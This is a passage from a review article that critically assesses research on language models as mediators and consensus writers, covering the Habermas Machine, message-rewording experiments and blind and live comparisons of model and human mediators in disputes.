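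Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly in proportion. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If everyone in the majority scored +1 on the line and everyone in the minority scored −1, the first statement would land at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 and the revised one at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The revision therefore moves the statement towards the minority but leaves it on the majority's side. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision incorporates the objections.

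The measure is rough. People's scores on the line correlated at 0.64 with the positions they reported, so they accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in those positions. A statement's score shows which way it leans, not whether it contains the minority's reasons, and a text could move towards the middle by becoming vaguer. These figures are also averages, so Chooi and colleagues object that they protect no particular minority.

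Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that outside raters saw an advantage for the model on the majority's position, but no difference between model and human in including the minority's view. This is compatible with the finding that the model gave minorities extra weight, because that weight appeared only in revised statements. The experiment with human mediators had no critiques, so the raters compared first attempts, and no human mediator had the chance to revise. A person who had read the same objections might have given the minority just as much weight. The experiments therefore support the claim that the system responds to dissent when people express it, but not the claim that it does so better than a human.

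An example in *habermas machine*, taken from the study's supplementary material, shows what can happen when a dissenter stops objecting. A group discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsion but mostly opposed it, and proposed that the government raise turnout by gentler means, an idea no member had suggested. One participant, who favoured compulsory voting, dropped out before the critiques. The revised statements differed from the first only in small details. Four of the five participants ended up opposed to fining non-voters, and the dissenter still disagreed.

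Minority views may fare worse in larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarised 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States on ten questions. The summaries systematically under-represented minority positions. The models wrote ordinary summaries, with no simulated election or critiques, so this is not a finding about the Habermas Machine. A smaller model, trained on 3,600 human judgements, scored the summaries, and its ratings correlated only about 0.48 with people's on the 900 judgements held back for testing. Still, the study suggests that a model drafting on its own will tend to neglect minority views, and that any protection for them has to come from other steps in the process.

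### Whether this counts as deliberation

Several philosophers and political theorists accept the experiments' measurements but object to the definition of success. In democratic theory, deliberation means that people give each other reasons and can change their views in response. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, allows that artificial intelligence could benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it includes everyone's moral outlook. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe's argument as one about autonomy. On this reading of Habermas, honest discussion requires openness to agreement, but its purpose is not to produce agreement.

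Palomo Hernández (2025) develops the objection in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*. Participants write and evaluate alone, so they never have to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. The system takes their preferences as given and searches for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation is supposed to give people reasons to reconsider their preferences. The system must also end with a statement, so a group can't conclude that its members are irreconcilable.

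Some of his criticisms are weaker. He argues that the designers have a utilitarian idea of fairness, but he bases this on the averaging formula in the 2022 precursor, and the Habermas Machine uses ranked ballots instead. He also objects to letting a language model and its designers choose the questions, but he concedes that a group could use the system on its own questions.

In reply to the general point about agreement, Tessler and colleagues define common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, without necessarily believing them deeply. They say a group statement could include both points of agreement and points of disagreement. People can reject the statement, which is meant to inform later decisions, not replace them.

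The reply answers the criticism that the machine must manufacture consensus, since a statement that records a disagreement would be a legitimate output. It does less to answer the criticism of how the system chooses statements, because a draft that accurately describes a disagreement wins only if the reward model predicts that members will rank it highly. Members could mark a statement "strongly disagree", but the exercise always ended with a statement, so the experiments contain no equivalent of an impasse. The reply also doesn't change the fact that participants had no one to argue with.

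Zaghouani proposes measuring what endorsement leaves out. One of his measures, erasure, compares each critique that someone has flagged as important with the clause in the group statement closest to it in meaning, and imposes a penalty that grows with the distance between them. It is designed to detect when a serious objection disappears even though the average minority weight looks adequate. He would also let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. He offers these proposals as a blueprint for others to test.

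In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra calls the findings statistically sound but points out that the researchers did not measure respect, trust or empathy between participants. Without those measures, he argues, nobody can tell whether the machine eased a conflict or found wording that hid it. The professional mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed would probably sympathise, since several judged their own work by whether the parties could get along afterwards.

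Tessler and colleagues largely concede this. They argue that private exchanges with a machine spare people the pressure to say what others want to hear but do little to build trust or empathy, and they regard it as an open question whether a proposal needs trust and empathy to last. They point to surveys from the experiments, in which participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt pressed to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. These answers are encouraging about the process, but they do not show whether a person who wants more immigration thought any better of one who wants less.

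The same 2026 assessment is more cautious about the system's advantages than the 2024 article. It describes human mediators as competitive with the model in groups of up to five, the only sizes tested, and bases the case for the model on scale, since no person could combine a thousand opinions in an afternoon. But it warns that optimising for endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements, and that it would be hard to check whether a summary of a thousand opinions had invented some of them.

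As a remedy, the researchers suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table. It would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. The researchers have not tested this. A view held by one person at each table could disappear in the first round, even though 100 people share it.

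They also list conditions that the experiments did not reproduce. The system assumes that people report their opinions sincerely, but repeat users might learn to exaggerate to pull the statement their way. The reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Real political stakes could make participants less willing to act in good faith. Some people may not take part at all, since a German survey described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* found people less willing to join deliberation run by AI.

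### Replications and extensions

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. The citizens' assembly was a loose replication, run by the same researchers with the same system. The margin of 56 to 44 therefore comes from one experiment with 75 groups, which used a drafting model that is now several generations old. A current model or a trained human mediator might do better.

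Later studies have reused the data or changed the task. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses data from a 2023 British experiment of the same design, with 1,034 participants, to study how vulnerable and robust language models are in this role. It uses only the opinions participants wrote at the start, so it offers no new evidence on which statements they prefer.

*From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) had three off-the-shelf models (ChatGPT 4.0, Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba) propose consensus positions on topics such as climate change, and revise them until participants accepted. All three models reached an accepted position, but ChatGPT needed fewer attempts than the other two, and its accepted proposals stayed closest to what participants had first written. The result is hard to interpret because the study's key measure was the similarity between the texts. A proposal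 close to everyone's starting point may be a good compromise, or it may only repeat what people already had in common.

*Habermolt* (2026) departs furthest from the original design by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It notes that an AI mediator saves the mediator's time but not that of the participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. AI representatives would remove the limit set by participants' attention, but people's preferences would then be a model's predictions from the first step, whereas the Habermas Machine at least begins with a paragraph that each person wrote.

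## Experiments that use a model to reword what disputants say to each other

In most of the studies below, people argue with each other directly, whereas members of the groups that used the Habermas Machine never spoke to one another. The model in these studies works on single messages. It may offer the sender a calmer version before the message goes out, or add a message of its own to the thread.

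### What a rewording should change and what it should keep

A hostile message usually mixes what the recipient needs to know with things that make them stop reading. Reframing is meant to separate the two. The reworded message should change the tone, drop the insults and guesses about motive, and, where it is honest to do so, acknowledge that the other side may have a point of view. It should keep the claim about what happened and who is responsible, and the demand, including the deadline and what the sender will do if the answer is no.

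Suppose a customer writes this to her wedding photographer:

> You're a liar and a thief. You promised me the photos by 1 June. It's August, you've ignored four emails, and I bet you've lost them. Send me all of them by Friday or give me back my £600, or I'm going to the small claims court.

A good rewording might read:

> You promised me the photos by 1 June. It is now August and you haven't answered my four emails. There may be a reason I don't know about. If something has happened to the files, please tell me. I need all the photos by Friday or my £600 back. Otherwise I will go to the small claims court.

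And a bad one:

> I know how busy you must be, and it seems the photos have taken a little longer than we hoped. It would be lovely to find a solution that works for both of us before we think about other options.

| In the original | Good rewording | Bad rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Two insults | Gone | Gone |
| A broken promise with a date | Kept | Now a delay that nobody caused |
| Four ignored emails | Kept | Gone |
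| A guess that the files are lost | Now a question | Gone |
| All the photos by Friday, or £600 | Kept | Now "a solution" |
| The small claims court | Kept | Now "other options" |

The bad version is more polite, and a program that rates politeness would probably score it higher. But the photographer could read it, reply that the photos should be ready in the autumn, and believe he had dealt with the complaint. If the case reached court, he could also produce a message in which his customer sounds quite relaxed about the delay.

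Tone and substance are not always separable. "Thief" may be just an insult, or the customer may believe that he took her money without intending to do the work, in which case deleting the word deletes an allegation. Only she knows which she meant, so there is a good case for letting her approve the wording.

### LLMediator

*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) was an early attempt to build rewording into a dispute platform. The prototype is a chat window for small legal disputes, such as an unpaid loan or a leaking roof, and it uses OpenAI's GPT-4 in three ways.

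- It rewords a party's message. The platform scans each message for inflammatory words, and if it finds any it shows the sender an alternative. The sender can send that version, edit it, or send the original.
- It drafts for a human mediator. The mediator presses a button, GPT-4 reads the ten latest messages and proposes an intervention, and the mediator can add instructions or rewrite the result.
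- It addresses the parties directly, with nobody checking the message first. In the prototype this happens only when a party asks for it, and Westermann and colleagues treat it as purely experimental because of the risks.

One of their examples illustrates those risks. John had sold Jane a camera that arrived broken, and he asked why he should be liable when the postal service was at fault. The human mediator told GPT-4 to ask both of them about the camera's model, value and condition. The draft included those questions, but it first told John that part of the responsibility lay in how the item was packaged. Nobody had asked the model for an opinion on that, and its standing instructions were to stay neutral. Westermann and colleagues note that the message could appear to side with the buyer. A mediator reading the draft could have cut the sentence, but in the third use it would have gone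 straight to John. Because this is a single draft, systematic tests would be needed to establish whether the model tends to favour buyers.

Westermann and colleagues tried the system on fictitious disputes and judged the output themselves, without testing it on users. They thought GPT-4 appeared to keep the important elements of a message while changing its tone. The three before-and-after pairs they published only partly support this.

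In the pair about a loan, the sender tells a friend that the friendship is over, but the reworded message appeals to that friendship as a reason to sort things out. In the pair about a water leak, the tenant complains that the landlord did nothing and orders him to fix it. The reworded message leaves out the complaint and says the tenant hopes for a solution, though it still mentions legal action. The most serious loss is in the third pair, where a man writes that he *told* his neighbour about an overhanging tree on 3 April and cut it down when it was still there on the 15th. In GPT-4's version, he *noticed* the tree on 3 April. This version refers vaguely to "addressing the issue" but no longer states that he warned his neighbour, and the warning is probably his best argument.

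The instructions may be partly to blame, because GPT-4 had to keep the content and also make the message more encouraging for an amicable settlement. These aims conflict whenever the content is discouraging. Newer models with more careful instructions might do better. Still, in all three examples the message shifts in the same direction as in the bad letter to the photographer.

### Suggested rewordings in arguments about gun control

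Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) ran the largest trial of rewording messages between two people who disagree, described in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired those who wanted stricter gun laws with those who thought the laws were about right or too strict. The pairs discussed gun policy in an online chat.

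In randomly chosen conversations, one of the two people had an assistant built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. In every other turn, when that person wrote a message of more than four words, the assistant held it back and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point to show that the sender had understood it, another affirmed that the partner's view was legitimate without agreeing with it, and the third was more polite. The sender could pick one, edit it, or send the original.

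People accepted the suggestions about two-thirds of the time (1,798 times out of 2,742), and politeness was slightly more popular than the other two. That rate needs some caution because Argyle and colleagues also report that rewordings replaced only 899 original messages, exactly half of 1,798.

A survey afterwards measured conversation quality (whether people felt heard, understood and respected by their partner) and democratic reciprocity (their willingness to respect the views of opponents in general).

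| Compared with similar conversations without the assistant | Conversation quality | Democratic reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Partner of the person with the assistant, after one or more suggestions | Up 4 percentage points | Up 2.5 points |
| The same, after all four intended suggestions | Higher | Up about 6 points |
| The person with the assistant | No clear gain | Up by nearly as much as the partner |

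The partner's ratings are more informative, since the partner had no tool and was reacting only to the messages. The gains are real but small. Only 44 per cent of participants were in conversations that ran to the intended length. Argyle and colleagues compared these with equally long conversations in the control group, so the 6-point figure assumes that the suggestions did not affect who stayed. They report several checks that support this assumption.

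The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of the interruption, because people with the assistant had to stop and reconsider what they had written and those in the control group did not. Stopping may help by itself. Westermann and colleagues cite a finding by Twitter that users asked to reconsider an offensive reply changed or dropped it 34 per cent of the time.

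It also doesn't show whether the rewordings preserved what people meant. Argyle and colleagues sorted the messages by topic, such as background checks or school safety, and found that rewording left the mix of topics unchanged. This rules out large shifts in topic, but the bad letter to the photographer would pass the same test because it is still about wedding photos. In an analysis of tone, they found that the accepted versions contained more hedges, agreement and acknowledgement than the originals. Hedging does little harm in a chat with a stranger about gun laws, but it can weaken a claim in a dispute over money.

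The assistant also intervened regardless of a message's tone, so many of the messages it reworded may not have been hostile. The results are therefore about making ordinary political disagreement a little warmer, and it is unclear how far they apply to people who are already insulting each other.

### Whose point of view the suggestion serves

A newer trial shows how much the effect of suggestions depends on the instructions given to the model. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had 711 people in the United States discuss topics such as immigration in groups of three or four. The discussions ran for four three-minute rounds, and people could move to another group after each round. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance.

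They randomly assigned whole sessions to one of three conditions. Some had no assistance. In others, GPT-4o suggested messages that pushed the participant's own position firmly, even if that was divisive ("individual" assistance). In the rest, it also took the other members' positions into account, acknowledged their points and looked for common ground ("relational" assistance). The model wrote the suggestions from people's survey answers and the discussion so far, without waiting for them to type anything, so these were not strictly rewordings.

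The main outcome was how strongly people sorted themselves into like-minded groups, measured as a correlation (from −1 to 1) between the opinions of people who shared a group. With relational assistance, this correlation fell by 0.135 on average over the four rounds. The change per round was 0.056 lower than in sessions without assistance (95 per cent confidence interval 0.017 to 0.095). Individual assistance had no significant effect on the correlation, but the average opinions of different groups drifted apart faster with it than with no assistance.

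Under relational assistance, messages became more positive, more polite and less toxic, including those that people wrote themselves. Groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more mixed in the next round. This part of the explanation is plausible, but it is based on a correlation.

The contrast between the two kinds of assistance is probably the most useful result for disputes. A neutral platform might well choose relational assistance, but each party can now ask their own chatbot for help in putting their case, which is much closer to individual assistance.

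Participants in the trial sent 96.3 per cent of the suggestions they adopted unchanged, which also bears on how well a sender's approval protects against bad wording. LLMediator relies on this check, although people with money at stake would presumably read more carefully than strangers in a three-minute chat. In the relational sessions, the model wrote 37 per cent of the messages, but a quarter of the participants never used it.

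In May 2026 the researchers added a fourth condition, in which people saw standing advice to acknowledge others' points and use a cooperative tone, but got no suggested messages. The advice had no detectable effect on how people sorted themselves. This hints that suggested wording has an effect that advice alone does not, though the comparison is weaker than the others because this condition ran months later and was not part of the random assignment.

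Huq and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people thought less of a message when they believed AI had helped write it. This could matter a good deal in a dispute, where an acknowledgement has value because the other person appears to mean it. A recipient who suspects that a program supplied it may discount it or take offence.

### When the model writes to both sides

In some studies, the model posts in the argument under its own name. *AI-Driven Mediation Strategies for Audience Depolarisation in Online Debates* (Govers and colleagues, 2024) tested mediator bots with different strategies for handling conflict, drawn from a standard scheme that classifies them by assertiveness and cooperativeness. The review *From Divergence to Consensus* reports that the highly cooperative strategies did best. Readers were three times as likely to become less polarised with a bot that accommodated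 the debaters' concerns as with no mediator, while forceful and compromising bots did poorly.

Readers who saw the compromising bot were still 22.2 per cent more likely than those who saw no mediator to believe that the debaters could reach a consensus. So a mediator can make a dispute seem more solvable to onlookers without softening their own views. The readers only judged how a debate might go, and no debater received the bot's messages.

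The work on the discussion site Reddit is even further from real disputants. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, collected 737 threads in which two users had attacked each other, on subjects from parenting to football. Twelve language models assessed each exchange, picking out unfair claims and the points where the dispute escalated, and wrote a message to calm it down.

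Another language model then graded the results from 1 to 10, using thread-specific criteria that three models had proposed and human annotators had checked. All twelve models averaged between 7.8 and 8.4. Li and colleagues conclude that commercial models clearly outperform open ones, which anyone can download. Commercial models did get the top scores, but GPT-5 scored 8.21, the same as an open model with only 4 billion parameters and slightly below one with 8 billion. The small models may be surprisingly good at mediation, but with a model as judge and scores this close together, it seems more likely that the grading doesn't distinguish good mediation from competent prose.

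To estimate what the messages would achieve, Li and colleagues had a small language model play the Reddit users and write their replies. They say that mediation reduced toxicity, but they give toxicity scores only for the mediated threads, so a reader can't tell how large the reduction was. The balance of disagreement and politeness in the simulated replies hardly varied with the mediating model.

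They also compared the models' messages with ones that trained annotators had written for an earlier dataset. The models' messages were longer and much harder to read. They contained fewer questions and used "you" less often, which may sound less accusing but is also more distant. The human messages came from different threads, so some of these differences may be due to the arguments and not to who wrote the messages, but asking fewer questions is still a poor sign in a mediator.

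### Better conversation and settled disagreement

In the experiments with live conversations covered so far, the participants had nothing to settle. Argyle and colleagues did not want the assistant to change anyone's mind. Views on gun policy moved slightly in all conversations, but no more in those with the assistant. The researchers find this reassuring, since a tool that made people feel understood while steering them towards one side would be manipulative. In the trial by Huq and colleagues, only 6.4 per cent of participants ever changed their stance, so the groups became more mixed through people with different opinions staying together.

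A related experiment had a similar result. The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm* describes how 3,303 people in the United States and the United Kingdom took part in debates with arguments that GPT-4 had written in varying styles and tones. The researchers could improve the quality of the debate considerably by adjusting a few elements, but the University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025) reports that a better tone did not necessarily change people's attitudes.

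A better conversation may be enough for citizens who will go on disagreeing about guns, but the customer and her photographer need an answer about the photos or the £600. A calmer exchange might help them reach one, because people who feel insulted often refuse terms they would otherwise accept. It might also make no difference, or leave her worse off if the rewording blurred her demand. Wissler's review of human mediators found mixed results for reframing, so it offers little guidance. Hale and Gratch found that a language model reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did, but their model was mediating a live dispute and could also suggest terms.

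Argyle and colleagues also found no lasting effect on either outcome when they contacted their participants again almost three months later. This matters more for separated parents, who may need to write to each other every week for years, than for people whose dispute ends with a payment. A tool that reworded every message might sustain the benefit, or people might tire of it.

*From Divergence to Consensus* comes closest to measuring agreement. Its three models revised their proposals until participants accepted one. Thirty students at a Greek university held 75 sessions in pairs, on six questions about health, education, water and climate. After each rejection, the model asked why and then chose one of five strategies for the next attempt: clear up a misunderstanding, summarise, point out common ground, propose a compromise, or reframe the question.

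It is doubtful that the strategies caused the agreements. Most pairs that ChatGPT mediated accepted its first proposal, before it had used any of the strategies. The study had no condition in which students talked without a model, so they might have agreed just as readily on their own. Students took part in five sessions on average, with fellow students and nothing at stake.

The questions also made agreement easy. One asked whether to strengthen global cooperation on clean water or to tailor policies to each region, and a person could reasonably want both. The reframing instruction let the model shift the question's focus to make it more agreeable. Two students who accept a proposal for global cooperation adapted to local needs may have resolved their disagreement or may just have stopped discussing it. Only a harder follow-up question, such as who should control a limited budget, would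 show which happened.

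## Blind ratings of model and human interventions in recorded disputes

In a blind-rating study, a model and a person read the same written dispute. Each decides whether or how to step in and writes a message to the parties. Raters then compare the two interventions without knowing which is the model's. The design is cheap because it uses old or invented disputes and so needs no live disputants.

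### Fifty invented disputes

For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes about matters such as parcels, land and noisy dogs. Each dispute has four messages, two from each side, after which the mediator writes an intervention. In an example they showed at a conference, a customer asks a shop for a refund on an item that arrived damaged, and the shop blames the courier. The customer then threatens a formal complaint and a bad review, and the shop offers a discount on the next purchase.

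A human and GPT-4o each picked one to three types of intervention from a menu of 13, which the researchers took from Department of Justice Canada's *Dispute Resolution Reference Guide*. The options include encouraging the parties to exchange information, suggesting a break, moving the discussion from the past to the future, holding a caucus with each side, and proposing a solution. Both then wrote a message using the types the human had picked, with one or two sentences for each type, so the raters were comparing two ways of carrying out the same plan. One person rated the choice of types in each dispute and another rated the messages.

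| What the raters compared | Model better | About the same | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of intervention | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Messages | 60% | 24% | 16% |

Tan and colleagues report the first row as the model doing as well as or better than the human in 62 per cent of cases, including the 18 per cent that were ties. Counted the same way, the humans did as well as or better than the model in 56 per cent. Without the nine ties, GPT-4o won 22 of 41 disputes, and it would win at least that many more than a third of the time if both were equally likely to win each one. Raters called the model's choice "significantly better" 11 times and the human's only 5 times, which is weak evidence in the model's favour. But the safest reading is that GPT-4o chose about as well as the people did.

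GPT-4o's lead on the messages is much too large to be due to chance. Raters also compared the messages on understanding, impartiality, empathy and the quality of the proposed resolution. On each measure, GPT-4o did as well as or better than the human in 80 to 96 per cent of cases. The impartiality rating reflects a reader's impression of a single message, so it can't replace a swap test.

In one dispute, A asks B to take a photo of A off social media, and B refuses and makes fun of A. The human mediator wrote that B must delete the picture because keeping it up without consent is illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B instead post a picture they would both find funny. The rater preferred GPT-4o's message, probably because the human had ruled against B. Tan and colleagues found that their human writers often assigned blame or pressed a very specific solution, and that raters marked them down for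 it. But GPT-4o never plainly told B to take the photo down, which was all A had asked for.

The humans also misunderstood the disputes more often than GPT-4o did. The researchers found nothing harmful or invented in the model's 50 messages, but a sample of that size can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent.

The human competitors were the researchers and six law students, though the preprint mentions only the researchers. Neither they nor the raters had experience of mediation. Tan and colleagues add that none of the people who wrote or rated the messages was a native speaker of English, which may have given the model an advantage. Fluency would matter a good deal when writing a message but hardly at all when choosing an intervention from a list, and GPT-4o's clear lead was in the writing. This is the pattern one would expect if fluency had mattered, but it doesn't prove that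 fluency was responsible, because a model could also be better at wording an intervention than at choosing one.

The order of the options may have affected the other result. GPT-4o most often picked the second, first and seventh options, and Tan and colleagues note that models can be sensitive to option order. The humans also tended to pick options near the top of the list. Shuffling the options would have shown how much of each preference reflected views about mediation rather than list order.

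### The jersey dispute

A second group of researchers used real arguments between people about an imaginary purchase. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,061 people from more than 75 countries for thousands of such disputes, which they describe in *KODIS*. One person plays a buyer who ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and received a generic one. The other plays the seller, who believes that the listing never promised a Bryant jersey and that all sales were final. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They argue by text chat over four issues: the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review, and who should apologise.

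The two players read different versions of events, so they really do disagree about the facts. Each divides 100 points among the issues beforehand and can earn up to three dollars, on top of a basic $3.50, by getting what they said they wanted. Because people set their own priorities, some pairs have more to gain from a trade than others. The researchers measure this integrative potential by comparing the buyer's list of points, b, with the seller's, s:

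IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. If both sides divide their points identically, the fraction is one and the integrative potential is zero. If the buyer cares only about the refund and the seller only about the buyer's review, the fraction is zero and the potential is one.

Each player receives a flat 70 cents if the talks reach an impasse, but about 18 per cent of the disputes still ended with somebody walking away, compared with 3.5 per cent in a similar collection where people bargained over a deal and had no grievance. In one of the published dialogues, the seller calls the buyer a liar and a thief shortly before the talks collapse. Buyers tend to start out angrier than sellers. When the seller responds angrily, the buyer gets angrier and the talks often fail. In disputes that end in agreement, the seller usually doesn't return the anger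 and the buyer calms down.

The scenario has produced an unusually large record of people arguing under the same conditions, but it is only one scenario. Hale and colleagues warn that the players were anonymous and playing roles, while people in real disputes usually have a relationship and something to lose.

### When GPT-4 would have stepped in

A mediator can use the anger in these dialogues as a cue to intervene. In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a GPT model intervened more in KODIS disputes where the players were frustrated and in those that ended in impasse. A March 2026 workshop paper by Hale, Kim and colleagues, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, extends that study and gives the detailed figures.

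GPT-4 read each dispute one exchange at a time. After each exchange, it scored the seriousness of the situation from 1 to 10, chose a reason for intervening (escalation, impasse, miscommunication or unreasonable demands) and drafted a message. Its input did not include the outcome of the dispute or the players' later reports of how frustrated they had been.

Across 1,782 disputes between humans, the average score was 5.51 when the dispute ended in impasse and 3.16 when the players settled. Scores also rose by 0.76 for each standard deviation of reported frustration. Outcome and frustration together accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in scores, which is a lot for a model given no examples or special training.

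GPT-4 could clearly identify disputes that were in trouble. Its ability to predict them is less certain, because each average score covers the whole conversation, including the bitter messages just before somebody left. Scores rose over the course of the failing disputes, as they would if the model was only detecting how bad the dispute had already become. A stricter test would use only the scores from the first few messages. Even a perfect prediction of impasse would not show that intervening at that point would prevent it.

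### Two to one over novices

To get human interventions for comparison, the researchers hired crowd workers to play a mediator employed by an online retailer. Each worker clicked through five disputes message by message and could stop at any point to write to the parties. Workers earned an extra 50 cents each time they intervened in a dispute that had ended in impasse or stayed out of one that had ended in agreement. The bonus therefore rewarded them for spotting disputes that would fail, regardless of how good their messages were.

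Another 106 crowd workers then acted as raters. Each read one dispute and scored both interventions from 1 to 10.

| What the raters scored | GPT-4 | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| It makes a resolution more likely | 7.39 | 6.33 |
| It came at an appropriate point | 7.66 | 6.96 |
| It had an appropriate justification | 7.50 | 6.63 |

All three differences were statistically significant. When the raters had to choose the more effective intervention, 71 chose GPT-4's and 35 chose the novice's. That margin is wider than the Habermas Machine's 56 to 44 over human mediators, but the tasks and the human competitors differ too much for a close comparison.

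The raters saw interventions from only 20 disputes, so on average about five people judged each pair. Five favorable ratings of the same message provide less evidence about GPT-4 than favorable ratings of five different messages, but the analysis treats them as equally informative. The researchers also picked only disputes in which both the model and the novice chose to intervene. This excludes every case where either chose not to, so the timing scores cannot show which of them interrupts too often.

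### What the raters may have been responding to

Raters who aren't told who wrote a message still see its style, which can hint at whether the author was a model. When Li and colleagues compared messages for Reddit arguments, the models' messages were longer and denser than the humans' by about 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations. With a gap that large, someone shown one message of each kind could pick the longer one as the model's and be right more than 80% of the time. Tan and colleagues narrowed the gap by fixing the number of sentences for each type of intervention. Their raters still found GPT-4o's messages smoother and clearer, and the researchers suspect that grammar mistakes and expectations about how a mediator should sound may have influenced the ratings too much.

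They also think that phrases like "I completely understand" helped the model's scores. A rater reads that phrase once, in a calm mood, but a customer who has been waiting two months for a refund may find it irritating, particularly the third time. Researchers could separate style from judgement by having a model correct the English in the human's message without changing the content, then asking new raters to compare again. Neither group describes doing this.

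Untrained readers may also be poor judges of disputes. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) used an automated scorer to rate how close simulated disputants had come to agreement. Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with those of human experts, more than double the figure for a non-expert. Tracking agreement is a different task from picking the better of two messages, but someone who misjudges how far apart the parties are will probably also misjudge what they need to hear.

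Neither comparison used professional mediators as writers or raters. A professional might have asked a question where the novices proposed a solution, or preferred an intervention that the lay raters found dull. Tan and colleagues state that their results cannot show how trained mediators would approach the same disputes.

The biggest limitation is still that the disputants are absent. According to the Department of Justice Canada, a mediator's mere presence alters the dynamics of a negotiation, which cannot happen in a finished transcript. If GPT-4 proposes a partial refund and a rater finds it sensible, the rating will be equally high whether the seller would have accepted the proposal, ignored it or taken it as proof that the mediator was on the buyer's side.

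### Novices who behaved like the model

Hale and colleagues ran a follow-up to try to get closer to real outcomes. It is the second study in the 2026 workshop paper and does not appear in the 2025 one. They ran 98 new disputes over a jersey, each in a chat between a buyer, a seller and a novice mediator. The model took no part during the disputes.

The novice mediators had little detectable effect. They intervened at least once in about 83 per cent of the disputes. The players settled 81 per cent of those, compared with 77 per cent of the disputes in which the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators rated their own performance higher than the buyers and sellers did. They came from the same recruitment site as the novices GPT-4 had beaten two to one, which makes that result look less impressive.

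The researchers then deleted the mediators' messages from the transcripts and had GPT-4o decide, after each remaining message, whether it would have intervened. They measured how far its pattern differed from the human's by adding up the gap between them at every message:

D = |H₁ − G₁| + |H₂ − G₂| + … + |Hₙ − Gₙ|

Here Hᵢ is the number of times the human novice had intervened by message i, and Gᵢ is the same count for GPT-4o. If the novice stepped in once after the third message and GPT-4o would have done so after the fifth, the counts differ at two messages and D is 2. A small D means that the novice intervened at about the same points as the model would have. A separate measure was how often GPT-4o's message had the same purpose as the novice's when the novice intervened, such as dealing with an unreasonable demand.

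Novices whose interventions were more like the model's had better outcomes. In the half of the disputes where the timing was most similar, 11 per cent ended in impasse, against 29 per cent in the other half, a gap of roughly nine disputes. The corresponding regression was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Similarity of purpose significantly predicted fewer impasses (p = 0.013). Both kinds of similarity were also associated with better feelings about the outcome, the process and the relationship, though they explained no more than 12 per cent of the variation in any of these.

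Hale and colleagues write that mediators who act more like the model "induce better outcomes". Their data show only a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned novices to behave like GPT-4o, and the pattern could have several other explanations.

Similarity to the model might measure little more than how calm the players were. The first study found that GPT-4 judges intervention more necessary when people are frustrated, so it would intervene repeatedly in a furious dispute, while a hesitant novice would send only a message or two. In a mild disagreement, both will stay quiet, so their patterns will match, and the dispute will probably settle whoever is mediating.

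The length of a dispute could have a similar effect. If GPT-4o would have intervened once more than the human did, after the third message, D rises by 8 in a dispute of ten messages and by 18 in a dispute of twenty. Longer disputes may well be the ones that go badly, and the researchers describe no correction for length.

The similarity could also be a result of successful mediation. GPT-4o's input left out the mediator's messages but included what the buyer and seller wrote afterwards. When a mediator had calmed them down, there was less reason for either GPT-4o or the mediator to intervene again.

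Some novices may also have paid closer attention, which would have made them more likely both to identify the same problem as GPT-4o and to help the parties. If so, the model's diagnosis was good, but its messages might still not have worked. Researchers could find out by giving a random half of the novices the model's suggestions during the dispute, or by letting the model mediate, as Hale and Gratch later did with the same jersey dispute.

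## Live experiments with a model mediating a dispute

Hale and Gratch had a model mediate the jersey dispute live, so its messages could affect the outcome. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Fifty-nine sellers had no mediator, 50 had a crowd worker as mediator, and 55 had a model.

The sellers learned only in a debriefing which of the other parties had been machines. Those with a model mediator first spent about five minutes in a waiting room, as though the platform were looking for a person. The experiment therefore tests the mediator's messages, not how people feel about having a machine as mediator.

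### How the model decided when to speak

Two OpenAI models shared the mediator's role. After every message from the buyer or seller, GPT-5 mini read the conversation and rated from 1 to 10 whether the mediator should step in. If the score was above 7, the larger and slower GPT-5 wrote a message. Otherwise the turn passed to the other disputant, who didn't have to wait for GPT-5. The threshold came from an earlier test on recorded disputes, where a threshold of 7 led to more interventions in the disputes that ended in impasse.

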